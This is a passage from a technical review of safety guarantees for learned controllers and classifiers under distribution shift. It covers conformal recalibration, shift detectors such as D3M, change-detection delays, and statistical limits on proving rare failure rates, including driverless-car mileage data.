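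A stable point is not necessarily a good outcome. The software's predictions are accurate on average for the traffic they create, but a different prediction might have produced less congestion.

In control, a margin is stable if it covers 90% of the runs that its own controller produces. The example with the wrong direction has no stable margin, because with γ = 1 and runs of one time unit, more than 10% of the runs have an error above r for every margin r. Engineers therefore have to show that the errors depend only weakly on the margin before they can expect recalibration to work.

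### Recalibrating after each limited change

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues turn this requirement into a method. They divide operation into episodes and keep the controller fixed during each one. At the end of an episode with margin r_j, they use its runs to calculate a conformal bound q_j on the model error. The next margin must then satisfy

r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ·|r_{j+1} − r_j|.

The constant κ is the most that a run's largest error can change when the margin changes by one unit, so the second term allows for the effect of the update itself. Suppose the old margin is 2.0, the measured bound is 1.4 and κ is 0.3. Reducing the margin straight to 1.4 would ignore the change in the controller. The smallest margin that satisfies the condition is about 1.54, which is 1.4 plus 0.3 times the reduction of 0.46.

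If κ is below 1, a solution always exists and a simple formula gives it. If κ is larger, increasing the margin may raise the error by more than the margin increased. In the example with the wrong direction, κ is at least 2.

The guarantee covers one episode at a time. With the settings in two of the case studies, there is at least a 95% chance that the calibration set gives a margin under which at least 90% of the next episode's runs are safe, or stable if the controller uses a Lyapunov function. Over 20 episodes, the chance that this holds in every one could be as low as 36% (0.95²⁰).

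The margins also have to converge. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that each episode multiplies the distance from the stable margin by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), plus a sampling error. This factor is below 1 only if κ is below one third. They tested the method in three simulations, with κ set to 0.8 for an inverted pendulum, 0.3 for a robot in a maze of 17 round obstacles and 0.6 for a quadcopter. The convergence theorem therefore covers only the maze, where the margin fell from 2.75 to about 2.38 within roughly two episodes.

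The table gives results from the final episode of the first two simulations.

| Margin | Pendulum: runs within the bound | Pendulum: stable runs | Maze: runs within the bound | Maze: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 36% | 0% | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 98% | 100% | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated, no allowance | 99% | 100% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated, with allowance | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |

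On the pendulum, a single calibration worked as well as the full method. In the maze, a bound calibrated once fell 23 percentage points short of its 90% target, so its guarantee was false, yet no run was unsafe. This can happen because a margin too small for the worst error in a run may still be large enough near the obstacles. The maze results are good evidence that redesign invalidates a bound, but not that the repair prevents accidents. The repaired version's coverage was high partly because a correction for the small sample made it use the 198th smallest of 200 errors.

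The quadcopters had to fly through a corridor between columns, and a single calibration left the margin too large for them to get through. A large margin made them stop abruptly, which increased the gap between the model and the simulator. With an initial margin of 2, the quadcopters tried to go around the obstacles. Calibrating once on those flights would have given a margin of 0.671, at which the quadcopters entered the course and got stuck. Repeated updates reached a margin at which they flew through and kept the required distance.

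The guarantee still assumes that the process is free of random noise, that the starting states come from the same distribution in every episode, and that the controller always has an action that satisfies the condition with the current margin. Engineers also have to know κ. Its formula grows exponentially with the length of a run, so a growth rate of 1 per second over the maze's 12 seconds would multiply one of its terms by more than 160,000. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating κ from data, though the guarantee then holds with less confidence. They list κ among the simulation settings, so the results show that the updates work at the listed values, but not that those values are true upper limits.

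The first episode can also be dangerous. In the maze, the initial margin came from runs with no margin, and about three quarters of such runs left the safe set. This is harmless in a simulation, but engineers with a real robot would need a safe controller to start with.

### Limiting the change in actions

Conformal policy control, developed by Prinster and colleagues, starts with a controller whose rate of violations is already acceptable. The method applies to controllers that choose actions at random with known probabilities, so engineers know how often the old and new controllers would choose an action, even though they may not know how the world will respond to it.

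Suppose a delivery robot can take a corridor or a shortcut through a loading bay. The old controller takes the shortcut on 5% of trips and the new one on 60%. If the robot obstructs a forklift, a safety violation, on 30% of shortcut trips and never in the corridor, the new controller raises the violation rate from 1.5% to 18%. The engineers will accept a rate of 5%. They cap the new controller's probability for each action at β times the old controller's, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 100%. With β = 1.6, the shortcut is capped at 8% and the corridor keeps its 40%. After rescaling, the robot takes the shortcut on 16.7% of trips, and the violation rate is 5%.

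The engineers don't know the 30% in advance, so they estimate the violation rate from the old controller's records. They weight each record, as in weighted conformal prediction, by 3.3 for a short cut and about 0.88 for a corridor trip. The method also adds one imaginary trip, which counts as a violation and has the largest possible weight. This adds about 3 percentage points to the estimate with 100 records and about 0.3 with 1,000, so a longer safe record allows the new controller to take the short cut more often.

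The search for β starts from the old controller and stops before the estimate first exceeds the limit. Choosing the boldest controller that looks safe would favour controllers whose risk the sample understated by chance. Prinster and colleagues prove that the average violation rate is at most the chosen limit plus a term for how much β would change if one record were replaced. The exact weights require too much computation, so their experiments use approximations, which the theorem doesn't cover.

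In one experiment, a program chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot-arm movement, aircraft wings and healthcare use. The method kept violations of an artificial constraint at the 20% limit while prediction error fell, in some cases below the error without the limit. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Setting a limit kept that share under control, and the best results came with limits above 60%, probably because the program wasted fewer trials.

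A wasted proposal does little harm, so a limit of 60% makes sense there, but it provides little evidence about safety in a vehicle. The guarantee also requires the distribution of situations the controller faces to stay the same, but in a closed loop each action changes the next situation, and the likelihood ratios for individual actions multiply over a run. If each of 50 actions may become 1.1 times as likely, the whole sequence may become 117 times as likely. To limit the ratio for the whole run to 3.3, the engineers could allow a ratio of only about 1.024 per step.

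The method would at least have prevented the failure in the barrier example. The calibration controller never used a positive u, so the new controller's actions had an infinite ratio, and the method would have ruled them out for any finite β.

### Staying where the data are dense

An older approach keeps the system among states and actions that resemble its training data. The simplest version forbids any action in a region where data are sparse, but the actions it allows can still lead to a state where no familiar action is left. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) illustrates this problem with a drone that flies straight towards a tree because its next position is clear, until it is too close to turn away.

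Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, prevent this by rating each action by the sparsest data that the system will have to pass through later. If P is the density of the training data, the rating of action a₀ in state s₀ is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(s_t, a_t).

A low value of G is good. Suppose turning left has a data density of 0.3 now, but every action available afterwards has a density of 0.001. Turning right has a density of 0.1 now and can stay at 0.1. A rule that requires a density of at least 0.05 at each step allows both turns. G depends on the 0.001 for the left turn and the 0.1 for the right turn, so applying the same density threshold through G allows only the right turn.

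G borrows the logic of a Lyapunov function. From any allowed state and action, some next action does not increase G, so the system can stay above the chosen density forever. A program can calculate G by starting with −log P and repeatedly raising each action's value to that of its best successor whenever the successor's value is higher. Kang and colleagues show that planning a fixed number of steps ahead with the simpler rule is not enough, because for any planning horizon there is a case in which the trap lies just beyond it.

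Even with a large dataset, a system may be able to stay where data are dense only within a small region. Kang and colleagues consider a process that spirals outwards unless a controller acts. When the data come from random actions centred on zero, the system can remain in the densest region only very near the target. When they come from a noisy stabilising controller, it can remain in most of the dense region. The controller used to collect the data therefore affects which later controllers are possible.

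They tested the method on a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and the control of a patient's blood glucose. Kang reports that it performed better than the simpler density rule in several of these tasks. Performance depended heavily on the threshold. If it was too low, the hopping robot fell over, and if it was too high, the robot stood still. The main comparison used the best threshold for each method, which an engineer would have to find by trial on the real system.

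Kang and colleagues acknowledge that dense data don't guarantee an accurate model. The learned G can also be wrong on unfamiliar inputs, which is the problem it is meant to prevent. Kang and colleagues prove that a weaker guarantee survives such errors, but with the discounting they use in the analysis, this guarantee becomes weaker over time.

In the barrier example, an exact G would have ruled out both the new controller and the old one. The records contain no action other than u = −1, under which x keeps growing and eventually leaves the range of the data. An engineer would have learned that the data cannot support running the system indefinitely.

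### Which guarantees survive redesign

This circularity is most damaging when engineers compute a certificate once and then use it to build a different controller. An error bound measured along one controller's trajectories has this problem even if it is statistically perfect. Worst-case proofs avoid it if their error bound holds for every state that any permitted controller could reach and every action it could take. Clipping a learned correction also avoids it. But a proof whose bound comes from recorded runs has the same weakness as the barrier example, however rigorous the later steps are.

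Statistical certificates remain valid when they describe the controller that engineers install. For example, Majumdar and colleagues' collision rates already included the vehicle's effect on its own later inputs. If someone adjusts the controller because the certificate appears to leave a wide safety margin, the adjusted version needs a new certificate.

This work helps most with guarantees over a bounded shift, because engineers choose how much to change the controller and can keep the change small. They still need to know how strongly the process responds to that change, which κ represents. Adaptive conformal bounds also keep their long-run average guarantee, because it holds even for data that the system's own actions produce.

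A sceptic could accept this argument for a pendulum but not for traffic. κ limits how much the error changes when the controller changes, assuming the process keeps obeying the same laws, but other drivers can change their behaviour in response. If they learn from a cautious update that driverless cars always give way, they may start to cut in months later, and an estimate of κ from the first week would not include this effect. New calibration data would eventually record the habit, but only after the cars had driven among those drivers with the old bound.

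## Whether a departure can be detected and measured in time

The cars will keep using the old bound at least until their operators notice that other drivers have changed. Operators of any system certified for an operational domain or a shift radius have the same problem, because the certificate no longer applies once conditions leave the stated range. They need a warning while they can still act on it, and the warning is more useful if it includes the size of the change.

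### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The simplest monitor is a two-sample test, which compares a batch of recent inputs with old ones and calculates how often chance alone would produce such a large difference. On the coast where 2% of images used to be foggy, an engineer might set an alarm for three or more foggy images in a batch of 20. Only 0.7% of ordinary batches would trigger it. If fog rises to 30%, 96% of batches trigger the alarm, but if it rises to 6%, only 12% do. With batches of 200 and an alarm at ten foggy images, the false alarm rate is the same, and 77% of batches trigger the alarm when fog rises to 6%. However, each batch takes ten times as long to collect.

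Counting foggy images works only if someone already suspects fog. A test for any kind of change has to compare whole images, and with thousands of pixels, chance differences hide the real ones. In 2019 Stephan Rabanser, Stephan Günnemann and Zachary Lipton compared several ways of condensing the inputs into fewer numbers before testing them. Running the test on the outputs of an already trained classifier worked best overall.

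These tests also raise alarms for harmless changes. A delivery robot that moves to a hall with brighter lamps will receive different images, even if it stops as accurately as before. Operators who get many such alarms will start to ignore them.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe a monitor called D3M that is meant to ignore harmless shifts. ("Labels" are the correct answers, which someone usually has to supply.) D3M relies on the fact that many different classifiers fit the same training data about equally well. They agree on inputs where the data settle the answer and may disagree elsewhere. The method has three stages:

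1. Train the classifier with a final layer that represents a range of plausible classifiers instead of a single one.
2. Draw many batches of familiar inputs. For each batch, sample alternative predictions and record the largest share of inputs on which any alternative disagrees with the classifier's main answer.
3. In operation, calculate the same share for each new batch and raise an alarm if it exceeds 90% of the recorded values.

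Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm after 10 or 50 inputs. Detectron is an earlier method that also uses disagreement, but it needs the original training data and has to train new models during operation.

| Method | Tissue images from a new hospital: 10 | Same: 50 | Newly collected photographs: 10 | Same: 50 |
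|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on classifier outputs | 16% | 87% | 7% | 12% |
| Classifier trained to tell old inputs from new | 11% | 59% | 3% | 4% |
| Detectron | 97% | 96% | 37% | 83% |
| D3M | 89% | 99% | 40% | 74% |

On the photographs, the first two methods raised alarms about as often as they would have with no shift, while D3M did much better. On a small set of heart disease records, D3M's results varied widely between runs. With 50 records, it detected the shift 69% of the time, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. The classifier trained to tell old data from new detected it 98% of the time. In data from hospital wards, a model trained on patients from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm.

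The theory behind D3M assumes that the relation between input and outcome has not changed. If that holds and accuracy has fallen, the true relation is an alternative that fits the old data and disagrees with the classifier more often on the new inputs, so a complete search of the alternatives would find the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues also give a condition under which more disagreement implies lower accuracy, but no real shift can meet it. The condition requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, and no event's probability can change by more than that distance. An alarm from D3M shows that the training data do not determine the answers for the new inputs, but the classifier's answers may still be right.

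*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that approves a classifier for a new user's data only if there is good evidence that it will be accurate enough, and otherwise returns "inconclusive". The filter uses 12 signals from the classifier's output, such as its highest confidence and the gap between its top two answers, to estimate the probability that each answer is right. It averages these probabilities over the old test data and over the user's data. A statistical test then checks whether the average for the user's data is lower by more than a permitted margin.

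Nearly 29,000 experiments tested the filter on satellite images of different kinds of land use, with a permitted margin of zero. In about 8,400 of these, the classifier was at least 3 percentage points less accurate on the user's images, and the filter never approved it. The filter made some mistakes when the loss was smaller. The experiments are far from independent, because they reuse three trained classifiers and 46 sets of user images with different splits of the test data.

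According to Pouget and colleagues, the filter guarantees a limit on false approvals only if its estimates are as well calibrated on the user's data as on the old data, or if engineers know how much the calibration differs. Suppose the permitted margin is 3 points, and the filter estimates accuracy correctly on the old data but overestimates it by 5 points on the user's data. To compensate, it should approve the classifier only if the estimated accuracy is at least 2 points higher on the user's data than on the old data. Pouget and colleagues suggest measuring the overestimate with a small labelled sample from the user.

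### What the inputs cannot reveal

Suppose worn brakes double the delivery robot's stopping distance on every floor. The camera still records the same floors, and the program makes the same predictions. A monitor that receives only these inputs and predictions gets the same data whether or not the brakes are worn, so any test it uses is equally likely to raise an alarm in either case. If the test's false alarm rate is 1%, it detects the worn brakes 1% of the time.

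Mougan Navarro (2025) states in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* that unlabelled data can reveal a covariate shift, but identifying a concept shift requires labels. Engineers therefore cannot estimate the loss of accuracy without labels unless they make further assumptions about the shift.

A controller can check its predictions more easily than a camera system can, because it usually measures the outcome of each step as part of its next input. In the loop with the unknown constant *a*, the sensor measures x(t+1) one step after the model predicts it, so a change in *a* appears as a prediction error. If a car's camera system mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the error goes undetected unless there is a collision or someone reviews the recording.

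Even a covariate shift can go undetected if the monitor has to judge one input at a time. In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that a program cannot, in general, learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, for example, no learning method can approach the best possible detector for every kind of novelty, however much data it has. They also found conditions under which learning is possible, but these concern the unfamiliar inputs as well as the familiar ones. The National Academies similarly found that novelty detectors depend on assumptions that engineers cannot check before deployment. A detector's success at recognising snow and fog is weak evidence that it will recognise a fallen power line.

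### Following outcomes as they arrive

When outcomes are available, engineers can monitor the errors directly, but they have to allow for repeated testing. A monitor that runs a new test every day with a 5% false alarm rate has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days.

Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, solve this by treating monitoring as a series of bets. After each of the robot's stops, the monitor ranks the new prediction error among all errors so far. It starts with one unit of imaginary money, which it multiplies by 3 when the new error lands in the top tenth and by 7/9 otherwise. If the errors are exchangeable, each new one has a 10% chance of landing in the top tenth, so the expected amount stays constant, because 0.1·3 + 0.9·(7/9) = 1. The inequality that limits how high a Lyapunov function can climb then applies here too,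 so the chance that the money ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the robot operates.

If worn brakes push 30% of errors into the old top tenth, the logarithm of the money grows by an average of 0.3·ln 3 + 0.7·ln(7/9), or about 0.154, per stop. The money then grows from 1 to 100 in about 30 stops, provided the earlier record is long enough that the new errors barely affect the ranking. But the monitor loses money while the brakes are good. After 100 stops with good brakes, it needs about 76 stops with worn brakes to get back to one unit. Practical versions therefore restart the bet whenever the money falls too low. This shortens the delay, but the monitor then limits only how often false alarms occur, not the chance of ever having one.

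A bet against exchangeability can also succeed when the environment is stable, because successive states of a closed loop are not exchangeable even then. A monitor that ranks raw states may therefore raise a false alarm. Prediction errors, or one score per run, are better suited to the method.

In 2021 Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas proposed a monitor that tracks the failure rate itself. It maintains a lower confidence limit, valid at every moment, on the current rate and raises an alarm only when this limit exceeds the old rate by more than a chosen tolerance. Harmless shifts therefore rarely trigger it. But as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the monitor needs the true outcomes, immediately or after a delay.

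Detecting a departure can also require many observed outcomes. Suppose the acceptable failure rate is 5% and the actual rate has risen to 10%. With a 1% limit on false alarms, even an ideal test needs about 220 outcomes on average to show that the failure rate exceeds 5%. A hospital that can check one prediction in 20 would treat about 4,500 patients while collecting that many outcomes.

### Why the size of a shift is hard to know

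An alarm indicates that something has changed but not whether the change is within the shift radius of a certificate. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the best-known result on this question in 2010. For a classifier with two possible answers, it takes the form

target error ≤ source error + D + λ,

where the source is the old environment and the target is the new one. D is the largest change, from source to target, in how often any two candidate classifiers disagree. Engineers can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. λ is the smallest total of source and target error that any single candidate can achieve, and calculating it requires labels from the target.

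To see why λ matters, suppose every "yes" label becomes "no" and every "no" becomes "yes", while the inputs stay the same. A classifier with a source error of 2% now has a target error of 98%. D is zero because the inputs have not changed, and λ is 100% because any candidate's errors in the two environments add up to 100%. The bound is therefore 102%, which is useless because no error can exceed 100%. Engineers without target labels would know only the source error and D. A total variation distance measured on inputs alone also misses changes in the labels, so it is only a lower limit on the full shift.

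Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, estimate both parts of the shift from labelled samples of the two environments. They point out that the usual definition of a concept shift compares the old and new relations at the same input, and so has no meaning for an input that never occurred in the old environment. They instead match the old inputs to the new ones in the way that requires the least total movement, with a small adjustment that makes the matching unique. The covariate shift is essentially the average distance between matched inputs, and the concept shift is the average difference between their outcomes. Their bound is

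target error ≤ source error + L₁·(covariate shift) + L₂·(concept shift),

where L₁ and L₂ limit how strongly the error responds to a change in the input or the outcome. Suppose the robot's average error was 0.1 metres, the inputs have moved by 0.2 units, the outcomes have moved by 0.15 metres, L₁ is 0.5 and L₂ is 1. The new average error is then at most 0.35 metres.

Estimating the distance is difficult when each input contains many numbers, because two samples from the same distribution look far apart. In 70 dimensions, ten times more data can reduce this false distance by as little as 3%. Chen and Xia correct for it by splitting each sample in half and measuring the distance between the halves. For example, if samples from different environments are 10.0 units apart and samples from the same environment are 9.9 units apart, the corrected estimate is √(10.0² − 9.9²), or about 1.4. Using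 the uncorrected figure would make the chosen radius about seven times too large.

The method was tested on about 9,000 enzyme measurements from 180 families, an average of about 50 per family. A model trained on 60 families predicted the temperature at which enzymes in the other 120 would lose their structure. The estimated error bounds were mostly just above the actual errors, and the model's failures were attributed mainly to concept shift. On a harder image task, the bounds were much looser but still rose and fell with the error.

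The method cannot give an early warning, because it needs outcomes from the new environment. With those outcomes, an engineer can also measure the new error directly, without any bound. The estimates are more useful for diagnosis. If most of the shift is in the inputs, reweighting old data may be enough, but if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the engineer needs new data. Random variation in outcomes, for example from dust that is sometimes on the floor, can also inflate the estimated concept shift, so an engineer might replace brakes that work properly.

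### What new labels can restore

Engineers do not need to know the radius if they can recalibrate in the new environment. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, do this without retraining the classifier. They use part of a small labelled sample to train an audit model, which predicts whether the classifier will be right on a given input, and the rest to calibrate a conformal bound that takes this prediction into account. The method then gives a larger set of possible answers where the classifier is likely to be wrong.

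Zhou and colleagues used between 200 and 5,000 new labels on synthetic data, and between 200 and 2,000 on tissue images and photographs. In the main tests, 10% of cases came from a changed environment. Ordinary conformal prediction, recalibrated on the same new data, reached its 90% coverage target on average but fell well short on cases where the classifier was unreliable. The audited versions covered those cases better without making the prediction sets much larger overall. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a good audit model, which is hard to train when labels are very scarce.

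Recalibration may produce a bound too wide to use, or no certificate at all. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how many labels it takes to certify a gate, which passes on an AI system's answer when it seems reliable and withholds it otherwise. The gate's precision, the share of passed answers that are correct, must be at least 90%, and the certificate may be wrong with a probability of at most 5%.

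Suppose 5% of the answers that pass the gate are wrong. With 179 labelled answers, the gate gets its certificate if at most 11 are wrong, because a gate with a 10% error rate would do that well only 4.9% of the time. The gate with the 5% error rate has about an 80% chance of being certified. If engineers want a separate certificate for each of several groups, such as types of request, each test has to be stricter to keep the chance of any false certificate at 5%.

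| Groups certified together | True error rate | Labelled answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

The number of labels needed depends much less on the number of groups than on how close the error rate is to the limit. A shift that raises a gate's error from 5% to 9% leaves it within the limit, but engineers would need about 30 times as many labels per group to prove it. Merging groups reduces the number of labels needed, but choosing the best groups to merge takes data. An ideal planner given the true error rates certified 15.7 percentage points more of the traffic than a simple method that gives each merged group a similar number of examples. A planner that used estimated rates gained only 0.5 points, or 6.0 points when it used separate data to choose between candidate groupings.

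Priye and colleagues then changed the environment of a gate for a program that sorts users' requests by intent. When they raised the share of requests outside the program's scope from 6.25%, the share in the original evaluation data, to 30%, the old gate's precision fell to 75.3%. They tried to bring precision back to the 90% target by weighting the old data to match the new mix. They also simulated a concept shift by turning a fraction of correct, high-confidence answers into errors, and recalibrated the gate with new labels.

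| Change | Remedy | Precision | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Concept shift, 5% severity | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Concept shift, 10% severity | New labels | no certificate | none |

With exact weights, the gate met the target again but withheld more than half of the answers. With estimated weights, it missed the target, so the guarantee was lost even though the form of the shift was known. Weights do not help with the concept shift, as with the worn brakes. The lack of a certificate at 10% severity is unsurprising, because a 90% target leaves no margin if about a tenth of even the most confident answers are wrong, and more labels would not change that.

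Priye and colleagues also tested a monitor that checks two signals at 40 points in time and obtains labels for 5% of the traffic. For a concept shift of 2.5% severity, they report only 11.3% detection within 2,000 probes, which is presumably the share of trials in which the monitor raised an alarm. If 5% of those probes were labeled, the monitor had about 100 outcomes. At an error rate of 5%, that gives an average of five errors, typically varying by about two, so an increase of two or three is hard to distinguish from chance. Priye and colleagues conclude that such a monitor reacts too slowly to protect the requests that the gate has already answered.

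### The race between alarm and instability

A slow alarm is more dangerous in a control loop, because the deviation may be growing while the evidence accumulates. The minimum delay follows from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, which is the average amount of evidence for the change in each observation. Evidence here is the logarithm of how much likelier an observation is after the change than before. Page's cumulative sum test, from 1954, adds up this evidence, restarts from zero whenever the total becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. For about one false alarm in every N steps, the threshold is roughly ln N. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that no method can do substantially better when false alarms are rare, so

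shortest average delay ≈ ln N / divergence per observation.

Suppose the operators accept one false alarm per million steps and each observation provides 0.05 nats of evidence, as when a sensor's average reading shifts by about a third of the readings' standard deviation. The detection delay is then ln(10⁶)/0.05, or about 276 steps. If the change also makes the loop unstable, so that the deviation grows by 1% per step, the deviation will be about 16 times its original size when the alarm sounds. If it grows by 10% per step, it will reach ten times its original size after about 24 steps, long before the alarm.

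Tolerating more false alarms doesn't shorten the detection delay much. At one false alarm per thousand steps, the delay is still about 138 steps, and a controller that runs 100 steps a second would have a false alarm every ten seconds. At one per million steps, it would have one about every three hours. At one per billion, it would have one about every four months, but the delay would rise to 414 steps.

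These figures assume that the evidence per step stays constant, as it might if the monitor checks the surroundings for a change in conditions. A monitor that checks predictions of the state can detect the change sooner. When *a* changes, the prediction error is proportional to the deviation, so the evidence per step grows with the square of the deviation. If the evidence starts at 0.05 nats per step, the alarm sounds after about 95 steps in the loop whose deviation grows by 1% per step, when the deviation is 2.6 times its original size. In the loop with 10% growth, the alarm sounds after about 22 steps, when the deviation is about eight times its original size. Despite the much shorter delay, the faster loop must still tolerate an eightfold deviation and have enough control force left to recover from it.

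The time between steps matters as much as the number of steps. In a chemical process that an operator samples once a minute, 276 steps take less than five hours. If the deviation grows by 0.1% per step, it is about a third larger by then. Monitoring is a reasonable safeguard for such a process because engineers have time to find the cause. A balancing robot that takes 100 steps a second completes 276 steps in under three seconds and may already have fallen.

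Fast loops therefore need margins that engineers set beforehand, wide enough to tolerate any change that could do harm before a monitor raises an alarm. A fallback controller that takes over at a fixed boundary avoids the delay of statistical detection, because a single measurement of the state can trigger it. But as parts wear over months, the process can drift away from the model used to calculate that boundary. A slow monitor has time to detect this drift and can help engineers decide when to recalculate the boundary.

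## How rare a failure data can rule out

An ideal monitor needs about 220 outcomes to show that a failure rate has risen from 5% to 10%. Dangerous failures in cars, aircraft and reactors have to be far rarer than that, so even a long test usually records none. A record without failures still limits how large the failure probability can be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If a value of p makes this chance smaller than 5%, engineers who have seen n clean trials can reject that value with 95% confidence. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

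(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a delivery robot has made 300 trips without a collision, its collision probability is at most about 1% per trip, with 95% confidence. One collision in n trips raises the 95% upper limit on p to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

The same rule applies to operating time. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years of operation. Running a thousand identical machines at once would still take about 342 years, and the design and conditions would have to stay the same throughout.

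A failure-free record also supports weaker predictions than people tend to expect. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) gives a formula for the chance that a system keeps working, based on the observer's earlier beliefs and the test results. For an observer who began with almost no information, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has about a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000.

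### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the requirements for some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how much testing it would take to verify that figure. A flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight averages about 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

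Butler and Finelli of NASA also considered whether engineers could predict a program's reliability by extrapolating from its improvement during debugging. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The extrapolation also goes more than eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data. Littlewood and Strigini warn that some large programs stop improving because each fix becomes as likely to add a fault as to remove one. There is even less reason to expect steady progress from retraining a neural network, since retraining can change the network's answer to any input.

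Slow systems are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives 1.3 years of testing instead of more than a million. A reactor's emergency shutdown system might receive inputs nearly that rarely, but flight control handles ten or more a second.

Computers have since become much faster. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at the debate after 20 years and accept that engineers can now simulate very extensive tests. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that judges the answers is right. They also deny ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show, although others often credit them with one. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

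Littlewood and Strigini disagree with engineers who conclude that safety cases should leave out failure probabilities and rely on good practice. They argue that people who disagree about which practices are good enough are disagreeing about how often accidents will happen, which seems right. Aviation shows that very low rates are possible. The National Academies put the fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. But that figure comes from millions of flights, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody could have known it before the aircraft entered service.

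### What 271 million driverless miles establish

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. That distance is 3 divided by the human rate. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

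Showing that automated cars are safer than human drivers takes much more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement. It objects that this and similar estimates are based on a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Its published rates imply three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance. The table compares the human rate in each area with the highest rate consistent with Waymo's record at 95% confidence, calculated in the same way as the rule of three.

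| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious crashes | Human rate per million miles | Highest rate the record allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| All five | 271.3 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

For the five areas together, the true rate is very likely at least 86% below the human rate. The company did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can check them. It could not classify some crashes because it had not obtained the police report. Even if it had missed three serious crashes, the reduction would be nearly 80%.

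The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo's main comparison combines them with serious injuries, and 271.3 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's figure even with no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The human rate of 1.09 also includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, so that comparison doesn't support driving on the freeways from which California removed the cars. A crash count also leaves out harms such as the blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut.

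Software updates raise a harder problem because miles driven by the old version are, strictly speaking, trials of a different controller. Earlier in 2026, Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. If it updated the software every six weeks, each version would drive about 24 million miles. If a version had no serious crashes over that distance, the data would show that its serious crash rate was lower than that of human drivers. The same mileage without a death would rule out only death rates above 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the human rate. The public would also have shared the road with that version for six weeks before the result was available.

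The old miles are still useful because they cover several years of software changes. If updates had often made the cars dangerous, the combined crash rate would probably have shown it. This is evidence that Waymo's process for checking updates works, more than evidence about any particular version, and it cannot rule out one bad update in a hundred.

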